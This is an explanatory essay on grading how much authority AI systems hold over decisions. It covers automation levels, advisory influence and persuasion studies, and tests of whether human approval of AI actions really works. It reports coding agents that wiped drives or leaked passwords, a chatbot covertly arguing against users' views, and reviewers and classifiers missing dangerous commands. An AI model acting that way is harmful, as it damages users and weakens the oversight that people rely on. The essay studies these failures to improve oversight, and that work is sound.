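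This also covers a point that Kaber attributes to the researcher Neelam Naikar. She thought that levels describe who does what, but that designers also need to know who *can* do what, because that determines how work might shift when circumstances change. For example, the model could have released something without approval in the quiet month, although it never did.

### Steps of unequal size

One-level moves on the ten-level scale can have very different consequences. Moving from level 7 to level 8 means that staff have to ask what the model did instead of being told, while moving from level 5 to level 6 means that all 10,000 payments go out if nobody responds.

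Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues argue in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) that it is not always clear which of two actions ranks higher on the scale. They also observe that even a thermostat is admirably independent within its small task. On the ten-level scale, a thermostat could rank above a trading system that needs a banker's consent for each billion-dollar order.

Levels can be ranked without being evenly spaced, just as runners who finish first, second and third need not be equally far apart. But people also do arithmetic with the ranks, which treats the spacing as even. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's risk formula for financial institutions, an agent with the maximum impact score of 10 gains 0.6 × 10 = 6 points for each step on the five-point oversight scale. Replacing approval of every action with a time-limited chance to intervene adds 6 points, and so does ceasing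 to pass exceptions to people when nobody was reviewing routine actions anyway. The definitions of the levels don't justify treating those changes as equal.

It is possible to build a scale with equal steps, at least for some decisions. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, represents an AI system's authority as a weight *α* between 0 and 1:

*final decision* = *α* × *AI recommendation* + (1 − *α*) × *reference recommendation*

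The reference recommendation comes from a separate process the organisation has already validated. If the benefits model recommended $600 and the reference process gave $400, a weight of 0.3 on the model's recommendation would produce a payment of $460, and each further 0.1 would add $20. The organisation would raise or lower the weight as it learned how reliable the AI was. In Dixon's simulations, this worked better than simpler rules when the AI was good, fragile or improving. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that pulled decisions towards the reference did best.

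The formula suits investment portfolios, which Dixon uses to test it, better than benefits, because an agency cannot blend an approval with a denial. The weight is also accurate only if the reference is independent of the model. If an officer produced the reference figure after seeing the model's answer, *α* would understate the model's influence. Even a perfect measure of influence would leave out the stakes, since a weight of 0.3 over a pension fund involves far more power than the same weight over a $400 claim.

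### Rating capability and permission separately

Bradshaw and colleagues wanted to replace the single scale with at least two dimensions, *self-sufficiency*, or how well a machine can manage by itself, and *self-directedness*, or how free it is from outside control. A machine with more freedom than competence is over-trusted. The reverse is under-reliance, and their example is the early Mars rovers. A large team of engineers micromanaged them because NASA did not fully trust the rovers' abilities and a failure would have been costly.

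In 2026, Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil turned a similar distinction into a review procedure that rates an AI system's capability and permission on separate five-level scales. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2014 petroleum engineers' workshop where a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful for automating drilling, and nobody did. Zheng and colleagues used levels for a different purpose. They wanted lawyers, risk staff and engineers to reach consistent decisions about what each AI system may do.

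| Level | Capability: what the system can do | Permission: what the company lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns a result when called, such as labelling an image | Does a small task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Recommends; people take every action |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to finish a task that people define | Acts with approval, or without it if the action is reversible or has other safeguards |
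| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits; nobody approves the steps |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitors it and adapts | Acts under standing policies, without routine intervention |

Reviewers may grant a system a permission level no higher than its capability rating, and they choose a lower one if the risk would be unacceptable. If the risk is too high even at level 1, the developers have to redesign the system. The drilling-data system, for example, has capability 4 and permission 3. A second system, which answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells, has capability 3 but permission 2, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down the well, and there is no independent record to check the system's answers against.

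This helps anyone who has been confusing the two questions, but it only partly answers the four objections. A company can move a system between permission levels 2 and 3 without reassessing its capability, which allows for change over months but not within a day. Zheng and colleagues also let some workflows in a system advance before others, but they rate the whole system's capability with a single number.

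The framework does not address how much a system actually influences decisions. Zheng and colleagues defend permission 2 for the wells system partly by arguing that a reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation, but they do not report how often reviewers do. One of their reasons for caution is the lack of an independent record, which would also make a bad recommendation harder to catch.

Permission level 3 is the biggest problem for a grader because it covers both actions that wait for approval and actions that go ahead without approval but can be reversed. The benefits agency would be at level 3 with an officer approving every payment. If it stopped requiring that approval and promised to recover overpayments, it could argue that it was still at level 3.

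The upper limit on permission is also doubtful for simple systems. New Zealand's rule for children turning 18 would probably get a capability rating of 1, so under the framework it could run only when a person called it, however reliable it was. Zheng and colleagues say elsewhere that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, which is hard to reconcile with the limits in their table.

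The two ratings are most useful to a grader when compared. Permission well above capability is a warning sign, one that would have applied to Michigan's fraud-detection software. If capability is well above permission, the operator could give the system much more control by changing a setting, with no new technology and perhaps no announcement. A grader should note either gap but keep capability out of the integration grade, which concerns who determines the outcome.

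### Choosing what to grade

The right unit to grade is a kind of decision, made in a particular workplace over a stated period. Products and whole organisations are more convenient to grade, but neither works. Two agencies could buy the same benefits model, and one could use it for advice while the other let it pay claims. A score for a whole company or agency, as in Barr's index, averages over decisions that people control and decisions they don't.

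Two cases are the same kind of decision if the same person or system proposes the outcome, the same people can stop it at the same point, and a mistake would do about the same harm. If any of these differs, the cases need separate grades. This is why Wisconsin's tool needed separate grades for approvals and denials. At the benefits agency, paying a claim and denying one go through the same queue, but a wrong denial harms the claimant and a wrong payment mostly harms the agency.

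Some important decisions are easy to overlook because nobody thinks of them as decisions about claims. The Defense Science Board's task force recommended looking at automation separately for the person operating a vehicle, the team leader and the mission commander. The same approach would help in an office. Suppose the benefits model sorts the queue so that the most doubtful claims come first. Since the officers have time for only 1,000 a month, the sorting determines which 9,000 nobody examines. A team leader would normally decide how to sort the queue, and that decision needs its own grade even if the officers make the final decision on every claim.

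A grader could keep dividing decisions this way indefinitely, since even claims from a self-employed plumber and a retired teacher differ a little. The grader can stop when a further division would not change the answers about who proposes an action, who can stop it, or how serious a mistake would be.

### Approving a plan and approving each step

Approval can apply to a single action or to a plan that leads to many actions. Zheng and colleagues put these on different permission levels. At level 3, a person supervises the work as it happens. At level 4, people set the goal, the limits and the measure of success beforehand, and nobody approves individual steps, even irreversible ones. They suggest that failures at level 4 come more often from a badly specified goal than from a badly executed step.

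Their drilling system shows the difference. When someone asks it to find and fix data gaps, one AI agent locates the gaps, another looks for the cause, and a third starts a repair job. Now, a supervisor approves the consequential repairs. At level 4, the original request would be the only approval, and the person making it would not yet know which repairs would follow.

How much a person decides by approving a plan depends on what the plan leaves open. Suppose the benefits model offers to clear 300 old claims. If its plan lists each claim with the amount to pay, the officer who accepts it approves each of the 300 payments. If the plan is a rule, such as denying every claim in which the applicant's stated income is more than $200 below the payroll records, the officer chooses the test and the model applies it. If the plan is just to "resolve the income mismatches", the model both chooses and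 applies the test. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls this property granularity. Whoever receives a task with a coarse objective may have to work out its parts.

A grader should therefore record the plan and the resulting actions as separate decisions. Under the $200 rule, the officer has approved a policy, but no one has reviewed the denials that follow. Under the plan with a full list, a human has approved the payments.

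Approving a plan can still be the better use of an officer's time. If she spent a morning testing the $200 rule on past claims, she might prevent more wrong denials than by clicking through 300 finished letters. But she could not notice that one claimant's employer had entered the wrong wages, because nobody would open that claim before the letter went out.

### A grading sheet

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that oversight should vary with features of the task, including how serious a failure would be, whether anyone can undo the effects, and how much effort it takes to check the result. Sending an email, for example, is irreversible, unlike drafting one. Most of the numbered levels leave out the severity of failure and reversibility. Zheng and colleagues' permission level 3 mentions reversibility, but only as one alternative to approval, so the level does not show whether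 anyone can undo a particular action. A grading sheet therefore needs one line for severity and another for reversibility. The effort of checking also matters, but a measurement of the reviewers' effect already reflects it, because it affects how many errors they catch.

The sheet below covers two kinds of decision at the benefits agency, under the arrangement in which an officer approves every claim.

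| | Paying a claim | Denying a claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | Pay a new claim, and how much | Refuse a new claim |
| **Who proposes** | The model, which also selects and compares the records | The model, which also selects and compares the records |
| **Who can stop it, and when** | An officer, before accepting it; if nobody responds, the claim waits | An officer, before accepting it; if nobody responds, the claim waits. The claimant can appeal afterwards |
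| **Measured human effect** | | |
| **Stakes** | $400 for an average claim; up to $4 million a month in total | A household goes without about $400, and may miss rent or meals |
| **Reversibility** | Partial: the agency can ask for the money back, but the claimant may have spent it | Partial: a successful appeal restores the money, but not a home lost in the meantime |

The line about stopping the action should always state what happens if nobody responds, since that distinguishes approval from a veto window. It should include people who can complain or investigate later only if they can also reverse the result, as the claimant may be able to on appeal.

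Readers can work out the level from the second and third lines, which put both decisions at level 5 on the ten-level scale, but "level 5" alone doesn't tell them the sums involved or whether there is a right to appeal.

Measured human effect is how reviewers change which actions go through. It might include their catch rate, the share of bad proposals they stop. The line is blank because the agency has a procedure manual and an estimate of its officers' time, but has not tested what the officers catch. A blank means unknown, and a grader should not fill it in from the manual. Replacing approval with a 48-hour veto would change the third line the same day, but if officers stopped reading the claims, the sheet would stay the same until somebody took a measurement.

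## Grading systems that only advise

When the benefits model only advises, it is at level 4 on the ten-level scale and has no formal authority. Its effective authority could still be large, depending on what the caseworker would have decided without it.

### How advice can settle a decision

A caseworker with a doubtful claim could pay it, deny it, or write to the claimant for a missing payslip. If the model's screen offers only "pay" and "deny", she may never think of asking for the payslip. The model can also frame the choice through its wording. "$60 over the income limit" and "within 3 percent of the income limit" could describe the same claim, but the second sounds more forgivable. Finally, the model can direct her attention, as it did when it left the doctor's letter out of its summary.

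Sometimes the model supplies the only evidence. For example, the caseworker may see a fraud score calculated from other agencies' records that she has no right to open, so she has nothing to weigh the score against. If the agency adds a chat window, the model can also generate counterarguments when she disagrees.

Organisations buy advisory systems partly for these functions. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements lists sorting cases, proposing options, condensing long documents and testing trade-offs as the main attractions for managers. Each saves the manager work by letting the system choose what she sees. An argument is probably the easiest of these influences to resist, because the caseworker knows it is meant to change her mind, whereas she can't object when the system leaves out an option she hasn't thought of.

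Careless trust in machines, known as automation bias, makes all this worse, but an adviser can steer people who don't have it.

### A rational judge and a biased prosecutor

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how far an adviser can steer someone who reasons perfectly. In its example, a prosecutor wants convictions whether or not defendants are guilty, while a judge wants correct verdicts and dislikes wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty.

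The prosecutor must by law report everything his investigation finds, but he chooses what to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge would acquit all 100 if there were no investigation, because each is probably innocent, and would convict only the 30 guilty ones if the investigation were perfect.

The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that is imprecise in the right way. It always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and it also points to guilt for three in seven of the innocent. For 100 defendants, the results are:

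| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |
| Judge's verdict | Convicts all 60 | Acquits all 40 |

When the evidence points to guilt, the probability of guilt is

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

which is just enough for the judge to convict. (If the tie seems like a cheat, the prosecutor could let one more innocent defendant go and still get 59 convictions.) She convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that only 30 percent are guilty, and she also knows that he designed the investigation to produce this result.

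The strategy works because the judge's verdict changes only when her belief in a defendant's guilt crosses 50 percent. She would have acquitted the 40 cleared defendants anyway, so the prosecutor loses nothing by making her certain of their innocence. That certainty lets him raise her suspicion of the other 60 to exactly the level he needs. The only limit on him is that her beliefs must average out to the true rate of guilt, 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The judge gains nothing, because she gets 70 verdicts in 100 right whether she follows the evidence or acquits everybody.

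A stricter standard of proof protects the judge, because if she convicted only at a probability of *t* or more, the prosecutor could get at most 0.3/*t* of defendants convicted, or a third of them if *t* were 90 percent. Robertson extends the example to a judge who suffers a loss from convicting an innocent person. If that loss is twice as large as her satisfaction from a correct verdict, she needs 75 percent certainty to convict, and the prosecutor can get at most 40 percent of defendants convicted.

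Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that anything the prosecutor can achieve with elaborate evidence, he can achieve with a bare recommendation that the judge always follows. A caseworker who always follows the benefits model's advice might therefore be reasoning correctly, and the model might still produce twice as many denials as a full check of the facts would.

The example assumes that the prosecutor reports honestly and that the judge knows how he chose his tests. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other way of communicating with such a judge would raise his conviction rate above 60 percent. But that limit holds only for people who reason as she does. A caseworker who doesn't know how often the benefits model flags eligible people could end up denying even more of them.

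### Values built into the recommendations

The prosecutor steers on purpose, but a commercial model can narrow people's choices without anyone at the office intending it, because its developer trained it to prefer some kinds of answer. Park defines a model's *behavioural feasible set* as the range of recommendations it can realistically produce after that training.

Suppose a model recommends option B with probability *p*₀ when the question is neutral. A customer can shift that probability by changing the prompt, but only by some limited distance *κ*, which depends on the training. Park measures the distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. To make the model favour option A, the customer has to push the probability of B below one half, which is possible only if

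*κ* ≥ −½ ln[4*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)]

The required distance is 0.51 if the model starts 90 percent in favour of B, and 1.61 if it starts at 99 percent. Customers cannot observe *κ*, so Park looked for its effects in an experiment.

He wrote 20 business dilemmas. In one, tests at a food factory show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. Option A is to keep producing and monitor the problem, and option B is to stop and find the source. In every dilemma, developers' published principles would favour B, while A served some legitimate business aim. Each model answered 50 times under a neutral prompt and 50 times under each of three prompts that pushed towards A by stressing shareholders, a looming bankruptcy or competitors.

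| Model | Dilemmas in which it favoured B under the neutral prompt | Times that pressure made it favour A instead |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

The two Llama models differ only in the later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and its developer's standards, so that training probably explains most of the gap between them. Park also asked both models to rank the claims of five groups on a company. The model without the later training put shareholders first in 69 percent of its answers and customers first in 8 percent, compared with 28 and 42 percent for the trained model. The trained model favoured different groups but was almost as far from treating all five equally.

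Some of this rigidity may be good judgement. Stopping a production line with rising contamination is sound advice in most circumstances, and a threat of bankruptcy is a poor reason to change it. The experiment involved no managers, so it is evidence of what a model recommends, not of what people do with the recommendation. But it does bear on the common practice of checking advice by rephrasing the question. If a manager describes the same dilemma to Claude in four different ways and gets B each time, those answers don't amount to four independent opinions.

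### Bail judges in Kentucky

American bail courts provide some of the best evidence on whether officials follow advice they are free to reject. After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge and describes the case, and within minutes the judge decides whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. From March 2011 the officers used a points checklist to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high.

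At first the officers could tell judges the risk level, but without a recommendation. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could override this recommendation by giving a reason, even one as short as "flight risk".

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Using records of about 131,000 cases, she compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not, before and after the law. Decisions to release without money bail rose by 50 percent in the cases that gained a recommendation. She also compared cases just below the cut-off of 14 points with those just above it, again before and after the law, and found a rise of about 40 percent.

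The law had also required judges to consider the risk level, which could account for part of the rise. Albright estimated that judges were already using it in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the rest, she attributed a rise of 30 to 40 percent in the borderline cases to the recommendation itself. She also checked people facing minor charges with no risk factors, for whom judges could learn nothing new from the score. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

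Most of these judges had learned nothing from the recommendation, so Albright looked for an explanation in their incentives. A judge can expect blame if someone they release then commits a crime, but less if the release followed official advice. Her results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if judges took the new law as a statement of what the legislature wanted.

*What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026), a randomised trial with about 4,000 Americans, found a similar pattern with a different kind of adviser. Some participants talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their household budget, and it generally told them to cut back. The conversation changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but it barely changed how well they understood inflation or how uncertain they were about it.

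Other evidence from courts gives less support to the idea that advisers are powerful. The American Constitution Society (2018) concluded in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia that risk tools had little or no effect on how many people the courts locked up, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. This is compatible with Albright's finding, since she counted first decisions about money bail, not people in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that in one large city, release rates fell sharply at the score where the advice changed from release to detention, yet judges also frequently overrode the advice.

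The Kentucky recommendation shifted some effective authority from judges to legislators. Before the law, judges had released about 32 percent of all defendants without money bail. To match that practice, the state would have recommended release only for scores below 4. It set the cut-off at 14, which covered 90 percent of cases, and the checklist applied the legislators' rule. A grading sheet should record who set the cut-off, because a model that set its own would be taking over much more of the decision.

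### Persuasion, open and covert

A bail recommendation is one line delivered over the telephone, while a chatbot can give reasons and answer objections. Two studies from 2026 seem to reach different conclusions about how much difference that makes.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in Britain rate a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. The AI moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions, had picked the topics and had prepared for about eight hours. In a separate test, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, compared with a conversation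 about something else.

Much of the advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were getting things wrong, which is a bad sign for any office that relies on its staff to notice a model's mistakes.

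In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

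Open argument had a large effect in both studies. They differ because Velez and colleagues also tested what happens when people talk to a chatbot for their own purposes, and there the effect nearly vanished. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through a debate.

An employer can come close to making staff read an AI's arguments. The benefits agency could put the model's case for denial on the caseworker's screen for every claim, which is closer to the open conversation than to the covert one. Persuasion also doesn't have to last as long at work. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring for an election, but a caseworker only has to stay convinced until she enters the ruling.

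People may also resist a machine less than they would a colleague. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more.

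None of these experiments involved officials ruling on a case file, and opinions about economic policy are probably easier to shift than a caseworker's reading of a payslip.

### What limits an adviser

*Competing advisers* can reverse each other's effects. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026) found that a chatbot could raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it, but that a later correction reversed the increase. But the second adviser has to be capable of disagreeing with the first. In Park's experiment, GPT and Claude each chose option B in all 1,000 of their answers under the neutral prompt, so a company using one to check the other would have learned nothing from the second opinion.

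*Independent knowledge* is a more dependable protection. The prosecutor gets his 60 percent only because he controls all the evidence. If the judge could properly investigate half of the 60 defendants he points to, she would find about 15 of them innocent, and convictions would fall to 45. General familiarity with a subject seems to help much less than facts about the case. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

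The *freedom to ignore* advice is also real. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Talking it over with ChatGPT or another person did not change what they chose. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the large effects found in experiments have not appeared in the outside world, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have strong reasons to use AI persuasion.

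Telling people an adviser's aim only sometimes reduces its influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), showing users a chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions reduced its effect on all 60 policy issues, but a simple label did little. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a shopping chatbot steered about 61 percent of people to sponsored products. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label, it steered 55.5 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

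### When to raise the grade

These limits are strong enough that advice should keep its advisory grade unless there is specific evidence against it. A grader should raise it to the level of human-approved action when both of the following are true:

- When the person and the system would have disagreed, the person usually ends up with the system's answer.
- The person cannot readily check that answer against evidence the system did not select.

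The second condition is needed because good advice also changes minds. If the model points to an overlooked payslip, and the caseworker opens it and changes her ruling, she has made the decision herself from the evidence. But if she changes her ruling because the model shows her a fraud score based on records she cannot open, the score has determined the ruling.

To test the first condition, the agency could have caseworkers rule on 500 claims using the original files, then show them the model's recommendations and let them rule again. They need the original files because a model's summary may leave out the grounds for disagreeing. Suppose they disagree with the model on 80 claims and switch to its answer on 60, which is 75 percent and well over half. People tend to stick to an answer they have already given, so the test may understate how often caseworkers defer to the model. Giving the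 same files to two groups, one with the advice and one without, would avoid that problem but take twice the staff time.

The Kentucky recommendation would keep its advisory grade. Judges had been demanding money from about 68 of every 100 defendants. A 50 percent increase in lenient decisions means they stopped doing so for roughly 16 of those 68, or one in four. They also heard about the alleged offence from the court officer and did not depend on the score. But judges varied so much that a grader who looked at one courtroom might reach a different answer from one who looked at the whole state.

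If the benefits model met both conditions, it would move from level 4 to level 5, and the caseworker's ruling would count as approval of the model's proposal. This evidence would not justify a higher grade, because nothing happens to a claim until the caseworker acts. If the agency has never run such a test, the grade stays at 4, the line for measured human effect stays blank, and the sheet should list any evidence that reaches the caseworker only through the model.

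## Testing whether human approval is real

The benefits agency still hasn't filled in the line for measured human effect on its grading sheet, and the override rate alone isn't enough to complete it. The agency can instead run a seeded-error test, planting known bad proposals among the real ones and counting how many the officers catch. The test has to recreate the conditions in which reviewers miss bad proposals, so it helps to know first why they stop looking.

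### Why reviewers stop reviewing

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An organisation automates a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine does it properly. The operator cannot follow the computer's work as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, quotes the passage.

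In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply another of Bainbridge's ironies to AI agents. They argue that overseers lose track of what the system is doing, as in Endsley's automation conundrum, and also lose skill because they no longer practise the work. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and the evidence is stronger for some parts of the argument than for others.

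The evidence is strongest that people pay less attention to a request they have seen many times. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, cites research showing this for security warnings. Coding agents can ask for permission hundreds of times in a session. When people then stop looking closely at what they approve, Anthropic's engineers call it *approval fatigue* in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

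Many requests are also hard to understand. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, such as wiping a drive or leaking a password. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions go through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the action would do (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. Yet *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that a developer has to judge both what the command would do and whether it fits the task. An officer at the benefits agency would be in a similar position if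 her screen showed "Deny: income mismatch" above a button marked "Accept".

Better wording would not help an officer who has nothing to check the proposal against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to a system more when its answer is harder to verify. Adding an explanation can make this worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of a model. They chose less accurately when the model was wrong and gave an easily understood explanation.

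Checking everything may not be worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) considers an AI reviewer that checks financial drafts, some of which contain one wrong figure. The reviewer can look up the correct figures one at a time, and nine lookups are enough to find any error. If each lookup takes 3 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, a full check takes 27 minutes and saves time on average only when more than 27/600, or 4.5 percent, of drafts contain an error. An officer at the benefits agency has even less reason to check, because checking takes up her own time and mainly protects the claimant.

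An officer may hesitate to override the model because she usually has to explain why, and she may look foolish if the model turns out to be right. The EDPS also reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from a biased one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers like these might read every file and still not stop the errors that the public cares about.

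The evidence on skill loss is thinner. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) found only one study that measured it directly. In four Polish endoscopy centres, 19 experienced doctors began using AI to help spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found an adenoma 28.4 percent of the time in the three months before the change and 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

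Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approval could affect the system itself. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the agent will produce more of them. This feedback loop is plausible, but they suggest it without demonstrating it.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested approval directly with its coding agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. In auto mode, a classifier reviews each action and blocks risky ones.

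Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

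The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode stopped 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how many commands each stopped that the other missed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

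The testers caught few of the commands that the software missed. They stopped only six of the 116 that auto mode allowed, or about 5 percent. Requiring every command to pass both the classifier and the tester would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 percent to 89.6 percent.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17 percent early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been approving commands quickly from the start.

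With more than a thousand testers, chance could move the 13.6 percent figure by only about two points either way. How well the figure applies to ordinary work is less certain. The testers were not working in their own codebases, and a programmer might be more careful with a command that could delete her own files. But people who know someone is evaluating them would normally be more careful than usual.

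Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment in an article where it argued that auto mode should be the default. The article doesn't compare how many *safe* commands the testers and the classifier would have blocked, even though a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode would also have let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

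The article includes evidence from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

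Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but they reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate proves little, since most commands are harmless and should be approved. The rejection rate for plans suggests that users do not accept whatever they are shown. Plans appear less often than permission prompts, describe the work in ordinary language, and arrive while the user still remembers what she wanted. However, the rejection rate does not measure how often users catch problems. A user may reject a safe plan because she has thought of a better one, or accept a good plan and then approve a bad command that was never part of it.

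### Radiologists with a bad adviser

Reviewers can also fail when they are looking at the evidence. One of the clearest measurements of automation bias, or careless trust in machines, comes from breast screening.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps determine what care a patient gets next. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced, but the researchers had chosen it. The first 10 ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

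| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the advice was right | Rated correctly when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Even they got more than half of the ratings wrong when the advice was wrong.

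Sánchez warns against applying these figures to real clinics. Nearly a third of the advice in the main set was wrong, far more than a clinic would tolerate, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The radiologists also never rated the same mammograms without advice, so the 12 cases may have been harder than the others.

In a later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at the same 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63 percent unremarkable without the AI and only 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers called 63 percent unremarkable both times. Experience protected readers completely in this study but only partly in the mammogram study. Both studies had only a handful of very experienced readers,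 so it's hard to say which result is typical.

An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, who looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it. The equivalent at the benefits agency would be an officer who reads the mismatches the model highlights and skims everything else.

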